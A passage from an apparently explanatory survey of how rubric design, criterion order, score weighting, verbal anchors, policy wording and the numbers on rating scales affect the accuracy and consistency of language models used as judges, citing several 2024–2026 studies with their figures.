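The scores on individual ELLIPSE criteria fit this explanation. When given only the criteria's names, Llama 70B scored cohesion 0.12 points below the human graders and grammar 1.04 points below. With the full rubric, it scored cohesion 0.55 points below them and grammar 0.95 points below. The gap between the criteria it scored most and least leniently shrank from 0.93 to 0.52 points, as we would expect if strictness about language errors had spread to cohesion.

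The rubric may also describe cohesion in demanding terms. Correlations between the criteria across essays would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report them. It is also unclear whether, or how, the scores influenced each other, because the printed prompt lists all the criteria together, while the method description says the judge scored each one independently.

#### Five grading methods on the same texts

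The report by Dev and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND, compares whole and divided rubrics on identical texts. The team tested five methods with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the whole rubric, and one score.
- **List of items:** one call for each item on an expert's checklist. Each answer is 0 or 1, and a program adds them up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into a small tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm fits their weights.
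- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for wording that reduces errors on practice texts.

The table compares the single rubric with whichever way of dividing it the team used for each set of texts. Each number is the average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Texts | Method of dividing | GPT-4.1: single | GPT-4.1: divided | Claude 3.5 Haiku: single | Claude 3.5 Haiku: divided |
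|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE: school essays | Decomposition | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| HarmBench: replies to harmful requests | Decomposition | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| BioTAQ: answers about biology | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| TwistDNA: logs of AI agents ordering DNA | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

Decomposition produced higher error than the single rubric for all five models on both sets of texts where the team tried it. This doesn't show that dividing a rubric always hurts, because the method also replaced the experts' criteria with a model's and fitted the weights to 85 synthetic texts. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights overfit those texts.

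The structure of the task may matter too. HarmBench tests whether a model complied with a harmful request, and a weighted sum can give a refusal partial credit for containing relevant details.

The list-of-items method is a cleaner test of separate calls because it keeps the experts' checklist. On BioTAQ, it reduced the error for the three smaller models and increased it slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many items at once. But BioTAQ has only 48 answers, and most of these differences are well within the uncertainty. The large improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest exception. On TwistDNA, separate calls increased the error for all five models.

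There is good reason to divide BioTAQ's rubric and add up the separate answers, because the experts' scores are also totals of one-point items. For most other tasks, the results support starting with a single call and dividing the rubric only if that reduces errors on texts people have already scored.

### The order of the criteria

A judge that scored each criterion purely on its merits would give the same scores whatever order the criteria were listed in. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether order affects the scores of six open models. HANNA provided 96 stories, with scores for coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, relevance and complexity. SummEval provided 400 news summaries, with scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

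The prompt asked for all the scores in one reply, each from 1 to 5, without explanations. The researchers rotated the list, then reversed it and repeated the rotations, so that each criterion appeared exactly twice in every position. This took 12 orders for HANNA and 8 for SummEval. Since the texts and criteria descriptions stayed the same, only the order could produce a systematic difference.

Six judges each scored six criteria in one collection and four in the other, making 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In 58 of them, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and collection. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for a SummEval criterion scored by Qwen3.5-9B.

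Such a gap is smaller in a combined score. If one of four equally weighted criteria shifts by 0.80 points, the average moves by 0.20, and shifts in other criteria may partly cancel that. But the full shift remains for anyone who reports the criteria separately, for example to tell a student that coherence is weaker than fluency.

Averaging over different orders can improve accuracy. On HANNA, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's average correlation with human scores from 0.201 to 0.290, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. The improvement was statistically significant in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and collection. Random orders worked about as well as perfectly balanced ones.

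These results are a reason to be cautious about per-facet scores that come from a single reply. Xu and colleagues did not test whether order matters when a prompt lists several facets but asks for only one overall score. Scoring each facet in a separate call avoids order effects, since each prompt contains only one criterion.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to combine facet scores is a weighted sum:

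combined score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here *x* is the score for a facet and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The advantage over a holistic rating is that anyone can see the weights and change them later without running the judge again.

If facets overlap, weighting them equally gives extra weight to what they share. Suppose a judge rates someone 5 for anxiety, 5 for worry and 2 for irritability. The average is 4.0, but if we treat anxiety and worry as one facet, it is 3.5. The neuroticism cues of Di Cursi and colleagues include both "Change my mood a lot" and "Have frequent mood swings". Questionnaires repeat questions like this to reduce the effect of a careless answer, but in a facet list the repetition makes mood swings count twice.

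Equal weights also don't give facets equal influence on the ranking. If every essay gets nearly the same grammar score, grammar hardly affects which essay comes first. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 70B the full rubric, its ELLIPSE scores had a standard deviation of 0.55 for cohesion but only 0.37 for grammar. In an equally weighted average, a typical difference in cohesion would therefore count about one and a half times as much as a typical difference in grammar. Dividing each score by its facet's standard deviation before averaging removes this difference.

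By contrast, a judge's strictness on one facet doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is the same for every text. But it can distort the ranking if the judge may decline to rate a facet, because a writer whose text gives no evidence about the strictly marked facet avoids the penalty and gets a higher average than an equally good writer whose text is rated on it.

Weighted sums also let a low score on one facet cancel a high score on another. This suits a broad trait such as extraversion, which psychologists usually measure by adding up answers, but it suits toxicity less well. A comment that scores 5 for threats and 1 each for insults, profanity and sexual content averages 2, but a moderator would want to see it. Taking the highest facet score instead gives 5.

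Asking for a separate overall rating lets the judge make such exceptions, but it hides the weights. Researchers can estimate the weights by collecting overall and per-facet ratings for many texts and regressing the overall rating on the facet ratings. The estimates are unreliable for facets that nearly always rise and fall together. The overall rating should come from its own call, because a judge that has just written six facet scores may average them.

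The best way to produce a final score depends partly on the scores the judge is supposed to match. If teachers graded essays by general impression, a single overall rating imitates what they did. Another option is to fit the facet weights to the teachers' grades, but this requires enough real graded essays to set some aside for checking the weights.

### Criteria that models write themselves

Some developers save time by having a model write the facet list. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) test this in *Learning to Judge*, using a framework they call GER-Eval. They asked five models to write criteria for four tasks: chatbot conversation, following instructions, summarising news and summarising biomedical articles. The models usually proposed five to eight criteria per task, many of them familiar, such as coherence and relevance.

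Siro and colleagues then checked how many of the models' criteria matched one that people had written for the same task. When the models saw only basic task information, 75 to 100% of their criteria matched for conversation, but 40 to 80% did for news summaries. This measure can detect an unusual criterion but not a missing one. If a model proposed five versions of fluency and relevance and omitted factual consistency, all five could still match a human criterion. An omission can matter more than any criterion on the list, as Ana and Ben's scores show.

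Siro and colleagues' measure of consistency gives little support for their conclusion that a model understands its own criteria best. They compared the scores each judge gave with and without worked examples in the prompt. Across five judges and four tasks, the two sets of scores correlated more strongly with the judge's own criteria in nine cases, more strongly with human criteria in nine, and equally in two. For conversation, all five judges were more consistent when using the human criteria.

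When several judges applied criteria written by Llama 3.3, their scores for conversation agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73 to 0.81. There was almost no agreement on biomedical summaries, where the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.19.

Who wrote the criteria is probably not the main reason. When the judges used human criteria, their scores correlated with those of human experts at only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversation. Models that can't tell whether a biomedical summary is accurate won't agree about accuracy, no matter who wrote the definition.

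### When a longer list stops helping

A new facet is worth adding if it covers part of the construct that the list leaves out. Adding activity and positive emotions to the extraversion list changes who counts as extraverted, which more phrases about gregariousness could not do.

Adding facets merely to average out errors soon brings little benefit. If each facet score has error variance σ² and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, increasing the number of facets from 6 to 30 reduces the error variance of the average only from 0.67σ² to 0.61σ². Adding more facets can never reduce it below 0.6σ², the part that all the scores share.

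Explaining each facet in more detail doesn't always help either. Dev and colleagues tested rubrics that a model had expanded through metaprompting. On school essays, these rubrics did about as well as the originals for most judges, but on HarmBench they raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436. The rewriting also changed the rubrics' content, so the tests don't isolate the effect of length.

Long checklists can still work when each item is a precise yes-or-no question. On BioTAQ, whose checklists had 1 to 22 items, the error of the list-of-items method fell as the lists got longer. Some of this drop occurs because wrong answers in both directions partly cancel in a longer total. The evidence for the longest lists is also limited, with only one question for each length from 17 to 22 items.

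A researcher can test whether a facet is worth including by removing it and scoring the same texts again. If the scores change no more than they do between identical runs, the facet adds nothing for that judge. If they change more than that and agree less well with human ratings, the judge was using the facet and the facet should stay in the list, provided that the human raters were judging the same construct.

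## The words attached to each score level

A facet list determines which evidence counts, and the verbal anchors determine how much of it each score requires. Many anchors are single words such as "low", "moderate" and "high", which order the levels but leave the judge to decide where each one begins.

### What an anchor has to settle

An anchor's main purpose is to mark the threshold between neighbouring levels. In the example prompt for neuroticism, 3 means "some signs" and 5 means "strong and repeated signs". A diary entry with one strong sign doesn't clearly fit either, and level 4 has no description.

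It also has to be clear whether the lowest anchor means the absence of the trait or its opposite. In the Kent State prompt it meant absence, so someone who talked only about repairing a bicycle could get the same 1 as someone who said that nothing worried her. An anchor such as "calm under stress" distinguishes the two, but texts with no evidence about the trait then need an answer outside the scale.

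Words like "high" also need a standard of comparison. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three human readers scored Korean essays using the same anchors for every school level. The students' essays averaged 43 points out of 100 for elementary school, 54 for middle school and 64 for high school. There were only two student essays per level, so these averages are just an illustration. If the anchors had described quality relative to the writer's age, all three groups could have had the same average. A model that scores one text at a time can judge what is normal for a ten-year-old only from its training, so a relative anchor should at least name the comparison group.

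### A vague scale rewritten

Suppose a prompt asks for the anxiety in a diary entry on a scale where 1 is very low, 2 low, 3 moderate, 4 high and 5 very high. Here is an invented replacement:

> Rate the anxiety the writer shows in this entry. Do not compare the writer with other people.
>
> 1 = the writer stays calm in a situation that might cause worry
>
> 2 = the writer has a worry, but it passes by the end of the entry
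>
> 3 = a worry remains, but it does not change what the writer does
>
> 4 = worry changes what the writer does once, for example by making them check, avoid or postpone something
>
> 5 = worry changes what the writer does more than once
>
> Cannot be judged = the entry shows neither worry nor calm in a situation that might cause worry
>
> If several levels fit, choose the highest.

The table compares the scores that a careful reader could defend under each scale:

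| Text | Vague scale | Observable anchors |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked the door four times before I left, and turned back at the corner anyway." | 3, 4 or 5 | 5 |
| "My boss wants to see me tomorrow. I keep wondering why." | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 |
| "The results come on Friday. I slept well and I'm not worried." | 1 | 1 |
| "Fixed the bicycle, then bought bread and milk." | 1 or 3 | Cannot be judged |

The new anchors narrow the choice of score, but they also change what the score measures. Someone who writes three pages about their dread and then goes to work as usual gets a 3, while someone who rechecks a departure time and packs a spare charger could get a 5. Raters can agree more easily on behaviour than on feeling, but behaviour may be a worse measure of anxiety. Only a comparison with human ratings can show whether the gain in agreement is worth a possible loss in accuracy.

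Researchers should leave entries that the judge can't rate out of the average and report how many there were. There is little evidence on how well judges use an option to decline a rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) offered a "Cannot assess / not applicable" answer to three language models and to Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The study didn't test the language models without this option. A version of Jev without it was more accurate on four of seven datasets, but that version also used a different rule for turning probabilities into a level.

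### How much detailed anchors add

In an early test, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) found that detailed anchors helped the strongest judge of the time only a little. The test used three prompts of increasing detail on eight datasets. The first contained only an instruction to rate a text's quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The third also defined the criterion and described every score level. For stories, a 1 for logicality meant "full of absurd things" and a 4 meant that all but one or two things made sense.

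GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the barest prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric. The full rubric raised the small Llama 3 8B's correlation more, from 0.294 to 0.352, but lowered Phi-3 Medium's from 0.367 to 0.334. Averaged over the judges, the full rubric helped more on unusual criteria for stories (0.273 to 0.340 on one collection) than on standard ones for news summaries (0.369 to 0.376).

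These models are more than two years old. Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, like Judge B's, so we can't tell from these results whether the descriptions moved the thresholds.

Current judges and human raters still differ in where they set the thresholds between score levels. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on the ELLIPSE student essays, 36.3% of the human ratings were at level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from Jev or any of the three language models. The judges read short descriptions of each level, whereas the human raters had the dataset's own instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the descriptions. For instance, the top level for grammar is labelled "native-like", and a judge that takes this literally may not give that level to an essay with even a small mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch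 propose replacing the label with observable features and adding sample essays for each level, but have not tested either change.

Two details weaken this explanation. Nearly half of the human labels were averages that fell exactly between two levels, and rounding them up increased the share of labels at levels 4 and 5. The descriptions were also good enough for at least one model, the Decider, which used them and matched the human label in 51.0% of cases, about as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%).

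### Uneven anchors in a Korean essay rubric

When a rubric has several criteria, the anchors also affect how much each criterion contributes to the total. The rubric in Park and Han's study has 16 criteria worth 100 points, and the structure of the anchors varies widely:

| Criterion | Anchors |
|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10: errors in under 1% of words; 5: 1% to under 3%; 0: 3% or more |
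| Suitable register | 5: appropriate; 0: inappropriate |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5: appropriate; 0: inappropriate |
| Creative content | 10: yes; 0: no |
| Sufficient evidence | 5: sufficient; 1: present but insufficient |
| Consistent thesis | 5: throughout; 3: partly inconsistent; 1: inconsistent |

The three readers, all students of Korean language and literature, scored six student essays and 24 essays by language models. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average than the students', and spelling and register accounted for 8.19 of those points. The readers gave the models' essays the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70.

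Maximum ratings may be correct, since language models make few spelling mistakes. But under these anchors, an essay with no errors gets the same score as one with errors in 0.9% of its words, while an increase from 0.9% to 1.1% lowers the score by five points. A yes-or-no decision about creative content is worth ten points.

Readers can disagree even when the anchors are simple. For natural phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the students, and another gave every model a lower one. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three readers was 0.23 for natural phrasing and 0.41 for creative content, compared with 0.82 for the total score. Words such as "appropriate" and "creative" leave the whole judgment to the reader, however few levels the scale has.

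The readers also gave 47 of their 1,440 scores between the printed anchors. The rubric doesn't define those scores, so two readers who both gave a 4 for consistency may have meant different things. A prompt for a language model can avoid this by listing the allowed scores.

These results come from human readers who helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models. They also guessed each new essay's source while scoring it, so their suspicions may have influenced their ratings. The arithmetic of the anchors would be the same if a language model did the scoring.

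### Changing the words without changing the meaning

A good judge should respond when new wording changes the standard and ignore new wording that doesn't. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read records of what AI agents had done and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe" according to a written policy, which listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as helping with fraud or sharing user data without permission. The judges chose between two verdicts instead of five levels, but the policy's wording still had to set the threshold between safe and unsafe.

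Weng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the policy in several ways. The examples below all start from a rule that an agent must not share private information without verified authorisation.

| Rewrite | Example | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Private information must not be shared unless... | Yes |
| Synonyms | "Must not share" becomes "is prohibited from disclosing" | Yes |
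| Exception first | Sharing is acceptable with verified authorisation; otherwise it is a violation | Yes |
| Weaker force | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | No |
| Safe behaviour first | An agent acts properly when it checks before sharing | Not quite: the default may change |

Three people checked 500 pairs of original and rewritten policies. They accepted a rewrite as equivalent only if they all agreed that it preserved six things: the force of the rule, the behaviour it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict in doubtful cases and the level of risk required. They accepted 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent at the first attempt, and the model replaced each of the others until a version passed.

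Some readers may still dispute these decisions, because the full synonym example also changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "authorization" to "consent". A home address can be private without being confidential, so a judge that treats the two versions differently isn't clearly mistaken.

#### The excess flip rate

Each judge read the original policy three times at temperature 0 and each rewrite once. A "flip" is a change of verdict on the same record. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the repeat baseline:

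excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − flip rate between identical runs

For each of the three equivalent rewrites, the table gives the excess, which is the percentage of verdicts the rewrite changed minus the baseline percentage that differ between identical runs. If a rewrite changes 14.1% of verdicts and identical runs differ in 5.0% of comparisons, the excess is 9.1 percentage points. The last column shows how many verdicts changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, without subtracting the baseline.

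| Judge | Repeat baseline | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception first | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

The paper's headline figure for equivalent rewrites is 9.1%, which comes from DeepSeek when the rewrite puts the exception first, although Gemini's figure for changes to sentence structure is higher, at 10.4%. DeepSeek's result is more dependable, because when Weng and colleagues collected new verdicts, the excess was 9.5 points for DeepSeek but only 2.1 for Gemini. Companies may have updated the models in the meantime.

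One such flip involved an agent that had republished health advice from a website. Human annotators labelled this safe, and DeepSeek agreed on all three runs with the original policy. When the exception came first, DeepSeek answered "unsafe" and cited the agent's failure to verify authorisation. Moving the exception may have drawn attention to authorisation, although the rule was the same.

The effect also depends on the policy. Under a second policy organised around different risk categories, GPT-5.4 mini's average excess rose from 1.1 points, the smallest of the four smaller judges, to 6.1, the largest, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6 to 0.5. So a judge that passes this test on one rubric may fail it on another.

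Even irrelevant additions to a policy can change a model's verdicts. When version numbers and log entries were added, DeepSeek changed nine verdicts from safe to unsafe and one from unsafe to safe. GPT-5.4 mini changed 16 to unsafe and five to safe. Such lopsided changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

#### Strict and lenient policies

The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and the lenient one used phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of the four smaller judges' verdicts. Of all 398 flips, only one went from safe to unsafe.

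The judges tested by Weng and colleagues distinguish real changes from meaningless ones quite well. With the baseline subtracted, the deliberate change had more than four times the average effect of an equivalent rewrite for Gemini and about 50 times for GPT-5.4 mini. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with "comparable strength". However, some equivalent rewrites still alter enough verdicts to matter in a close comparison.

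The two policies also differed on doubtful cases, where the judge had to answer "unsafe" under the strict policy and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. This difference may have caused many of the flips, but testing that would require changing only that instruction.

The new verdict may be wrong even when it flips in the expected direction. One of the datasets, ASSEBench, has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear when both labels agree, so that the human verdict doesn't depend on the standard. The four smaller judges still changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear records. Some of those changes may be justified, because the policies differed from the annotators' instructions, but the judges may well have overreacted.

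#### Clear cases and the frontier judge

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite. By this definition, 18–43% of the smaller judges' flips were unreasonable. Leaving out the rewrites that put the exception first lowers the range to 15–34%.

These shares are hard to interpret because they include flips that would have happened without any rewrite, and because they depend on the mix of records and rewrites. If a judge flipped at random, equally often for every record and each of the five rewrites in the first table, 40% of its flips would count as unreasonable, because three of the five rewrites are equivalent and two thirds of the labelled records that DeepSeek judged are clear. DeepSeek's actual share was 43%.

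A better measure is the excess flip rate on clear records, which was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini. Switching to equivalent wording changes some verdicts on clear cases, but far fewer than a reader might infer from "18% to 43%".

The paper also combines the results into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is perfect:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 · (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

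*E* is the average excess for the equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. *D* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and *U* is the share of unreasonable flips. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.70, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on whether its many malformed replies count as flips.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its model family, scored only 0.54, which the paper labels "fragile". Its entire penalty comes from *U*, which was 31% (1 − 5 · 0.3 · 0.31 = 0.54). That 31% probably reflects the judge's ordinary inconsistency rather than sensitivity to the wording, because equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the original policy did. All 118 of its strict-to-lenient flips also went in the expected direction. The separate results are more informative than the score, and GPT-5.6 Sol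 did well on them apart from its 6.3% repeat baseline.

### Judges that ignore altered definitions

A judge can also be insensitive to changes that should matter. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety definitions that conflicted with common practice. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of five sensitive topics as unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm.

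The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5% on average. They were about as accurate with the ordinary safety definition as with no definition, so a test that uses only an ordinary definition can't show whether a judge is following it.

When Alloula and colleagues defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges classified every item correctly, so the judges' difficulty wasn't a general inability to follow instructions. But some, including the Claude models, misclassified 15% to 45% of the items that were dangerous in the ordinary sense and unrelated to sport.

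The researchers then removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same items into classes 1 and 2, using the same altered definitions. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often and became more accurate. This suggests that they could follow the definitions, but that the words "safe" and "unsafe" led them to apply a standard learned during training. A prompt with an unusual definition of neuroticism could have the same problem, which would be easy to test by replacing the trait's name with a neutral label.

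These judges changed far fewer verdicts than those of Weng and colleagues. One possible reason is that leaning towards "safe" in borderline cases fits what models learn in training, whereas calling a request for help with self-harm unsafe goes against it. The studies also used different texts and models, and only the strict and lenient policies told the judge what to do when in doubt. Testing both sets of definitions on the same texts would help separate these explanations.

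### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A judge may be responding to the rubric's wording instead of the answer if a program can predict its verdict without seeing the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations for which doctors wrote specific criteria. Four models answered the patients, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from each criterion's text alone.

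The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Longer criteria and those containing words such as "fail" and "not" were more likely to lead to a negative verdict.

But we would expect the classifier to have some success even with a perfect judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 95% of answers meet the criterion "uses polite language" and 10% meet "gives the correct starting dose". A program that always predicts "met" for politeness and "not met" for the dose will usually be right without reading any answers. Bagaria and colleagues accept that difficulty could explain the link and don't claim that the wording causes the verdicts. Training the same classifier on doctors' verdicts would give a useful comparison. If it predicted those equally well, its success with the judge's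 verdicts would not be evidence of a fault in the judge.

The researchers also varied the answers. For each of 493 criteria, they had another model write one answer that met the criterion and one that didn't. The judge got both right in 37.7% of cases, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of cases, so this judge was only somewhat better than chance. It was a small model, so the result may not hold for stronger judges.

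Reversing the criterion while keeping the answer fixed had even less effect. The verdict changed as intended in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. For the first model's answers, the judge returned "not met" for both the original and the reversed criterion 82.4% of the time.

Some of those double rejections could be correct, because a reversed criterion may describe the opposite of something rather than its absence. An answer that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". Reversing the first criterion to "does not advise the patient to see a doctor" should always flip the verdict.

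## The numbers on the scale: range, sign and decimals

Two scales can have the same number of levels and the same verbal anchors but different numbers, such as 0 to 10 and −5 to +5. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) showed that the numbers alone change how people answer. In a survey of 1,032 German adults, people rated their success in life on an 11-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the steps ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose 5 or lower. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent steps, 0 or lower. With both scales recoded as 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 for the first and 7.3 for the second.

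Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. If the lowest step is 0, "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success, but if it is −5, the same words suggest failure. Someone who has had neither great successes nor great failures therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 and in the middle of the scale that starts at −5.

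The researchers also tested another possible explanation, that people dislike giving themselves a negative number. They showed 22 students another person's answer about satisfaction with his health and asked how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. The students guessed 1.0 visits on average if he had chosen 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 if he had chosen the equivalent −4. Because they weren't rating themselves, modesty or pride can't explain the difference.

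Negative numbers can also push answers downwards. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, asked 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change, on scales from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". For the effect on people in the world, 82% chose a step below the midpoint when the scale ran from −5 to +5, compared with 71% when it ran from 0 to 10. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that minus signs suited people who wanted to express how serious the problem is. Since the direction of the effect depends on the question, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

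### Sixteen scales for the same texts

In October 2026, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, published a test of how the numbers affect language models. They built 16 scales by combining three design elements:

- **Format:** continuous scales allow decimals, while ordinal scales allow only whole numbers.
- **Range:** the scales have 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign:** signed scales are centred on 0, such as −2 to +2. Unsigned scales have no negative numbers and run from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 20.

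Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, used every scale to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. One of the two prompts was "zero-shot", meaning it asked for a score without examples or detailed criteria. The other added a rubric. The toxicity rubric described hate, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and the model scored each before giving an overall score.

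To compare scores from different scales, Jo and colleagues converted them all to a range from 0 to 1:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here *r* is the score, *a* is the lowest number on the scale and *b* is the highest. Suppose a judge rates the comment "Typical nonsense from someone who never read the article". On a scale from 1 to 5 it gives a 2, so z = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. On a scale from −2 to +2 it gives a +1, so z = (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75, which is higher by half the length of the scale.

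Jo and colleagues used two measures of such changes, where *s* and *t* are two scales and *N* is the number of texts:

mean absolute shift = (1/N) · Σ |z on scale s − z on scale t|

category-switch rate = share of texts that fall into a different category on the two scales

The categories are low (below 1/3), middle (1/3 to 2/3) and high (above 2/3), so the invented comment switches from low to high. Whether a score switches category depends on how close it is to a boundary as well as on the size of the shift, so a tiny shift near a boundary can cause a switch when a larger one elsewhere may not.

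The researchers compared only minimal pairs, of which there were 40. The results were similar for all three design elements:

| What changed | Mean absolute shift | Texts that switched category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The construct mattered much more. Depending on the design element, 29% to 40% of texts switched category for toxicity, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Sentiment may be more stable partly because the judges rated most reviews as clearly positive or negative, which left few scores near a category boundary.

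The rubric made almost no difference. With it, the average results for each design element were within 0.007 of the zero-shot results on both measures. This suggests that the problem lies in turning a judgment into a number, since clearer criteria would otherwise have helped. More reasoning didn't help much either. When the three open models reasoned at their highest setting instead of their lowest, the switch rate fell by 1.1 percentage points for format and 2.6 for sign, and did not clearly change for range.

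#### Rounding and chance

Some of these changes are harmless rounding. Suppose a judge's underlying ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the judge rounds each one to the nearest allowed level. Rounding to three levels moves the ratings by 0.125 on average and switches the category of 17% of texts, while rounding to 21 levels moves them by 0.0125 on average and switches fewer than 2%.

When Jo and colleagues switched between continuous and ordinal formats, scores moved by 0.146 on 3-point scales and 0.078 on 21-point scales, while the switch rate stayed between 18% and 20% for every range. Rounding could therefore explain most of the effect on the shortest scales but very little on the longest. Verbal anchors may explain some of the rest, because the continuous scales labelled only the ends and the middle, while the longer ordinal scales labelled other levels too.

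The study also doesn't report how often texts switch category when the same scale is used twice, and the open models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the switching may be random. The reported fifth of texts is therefore an upper estimate of the scale's effect.

### Negative numbers and constructs with one pole

The toxicity results can't be due to chance, because the scores moved in one direction. The judges placed 47% to 52% of comments in the high category on continuous signed scales, but only 12% to 22% on continuous unsigned scales.

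Jo and colleagues' explanation resembles the one Schwarz and colleagues gave for people. Political leaning and sentiment have two opposite poles with a neutral point between them, so a scale from −5 to +5 fits them. Toxicity has only one pole, since a comment can't be less toxic than not toxic at all. The judges seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" and used only the upper half of the signed scale, even though their instructions were to give text without toxicity the lowest score. After conversion, a harmless comment gets 0.5 instead of 0, and a mildly rude one can land in the high category.

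By the dataset's human labels, 43% of the comments belong in the high category, which is closer to the results from the signed scales. This doesn't show which scale is better, because the labels give the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. A mild insult that every annotator called toxic would score 1.

Toxicity was the only one-pole construct in the study, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that it may also differ from the others in other respects. Repeating the test with other one-pole constructs, such as anxiety or threat, would show whether the effect is general. Another test would use the same comments but rate them on a two-pole construct, from hostile to friendly. If the explanation is right, the difference between signed and unsigned scales should then shrink.

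Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for one-pole constructs, with the lowest number meaning that the construct is absent. Schwarz and colleagues gave survey designers the same advice in 1991. For a personality trait, the right choice depends on whether the lowest anchor means the trait's absence or its opposite.

### Is 0 to 5 the best scale?

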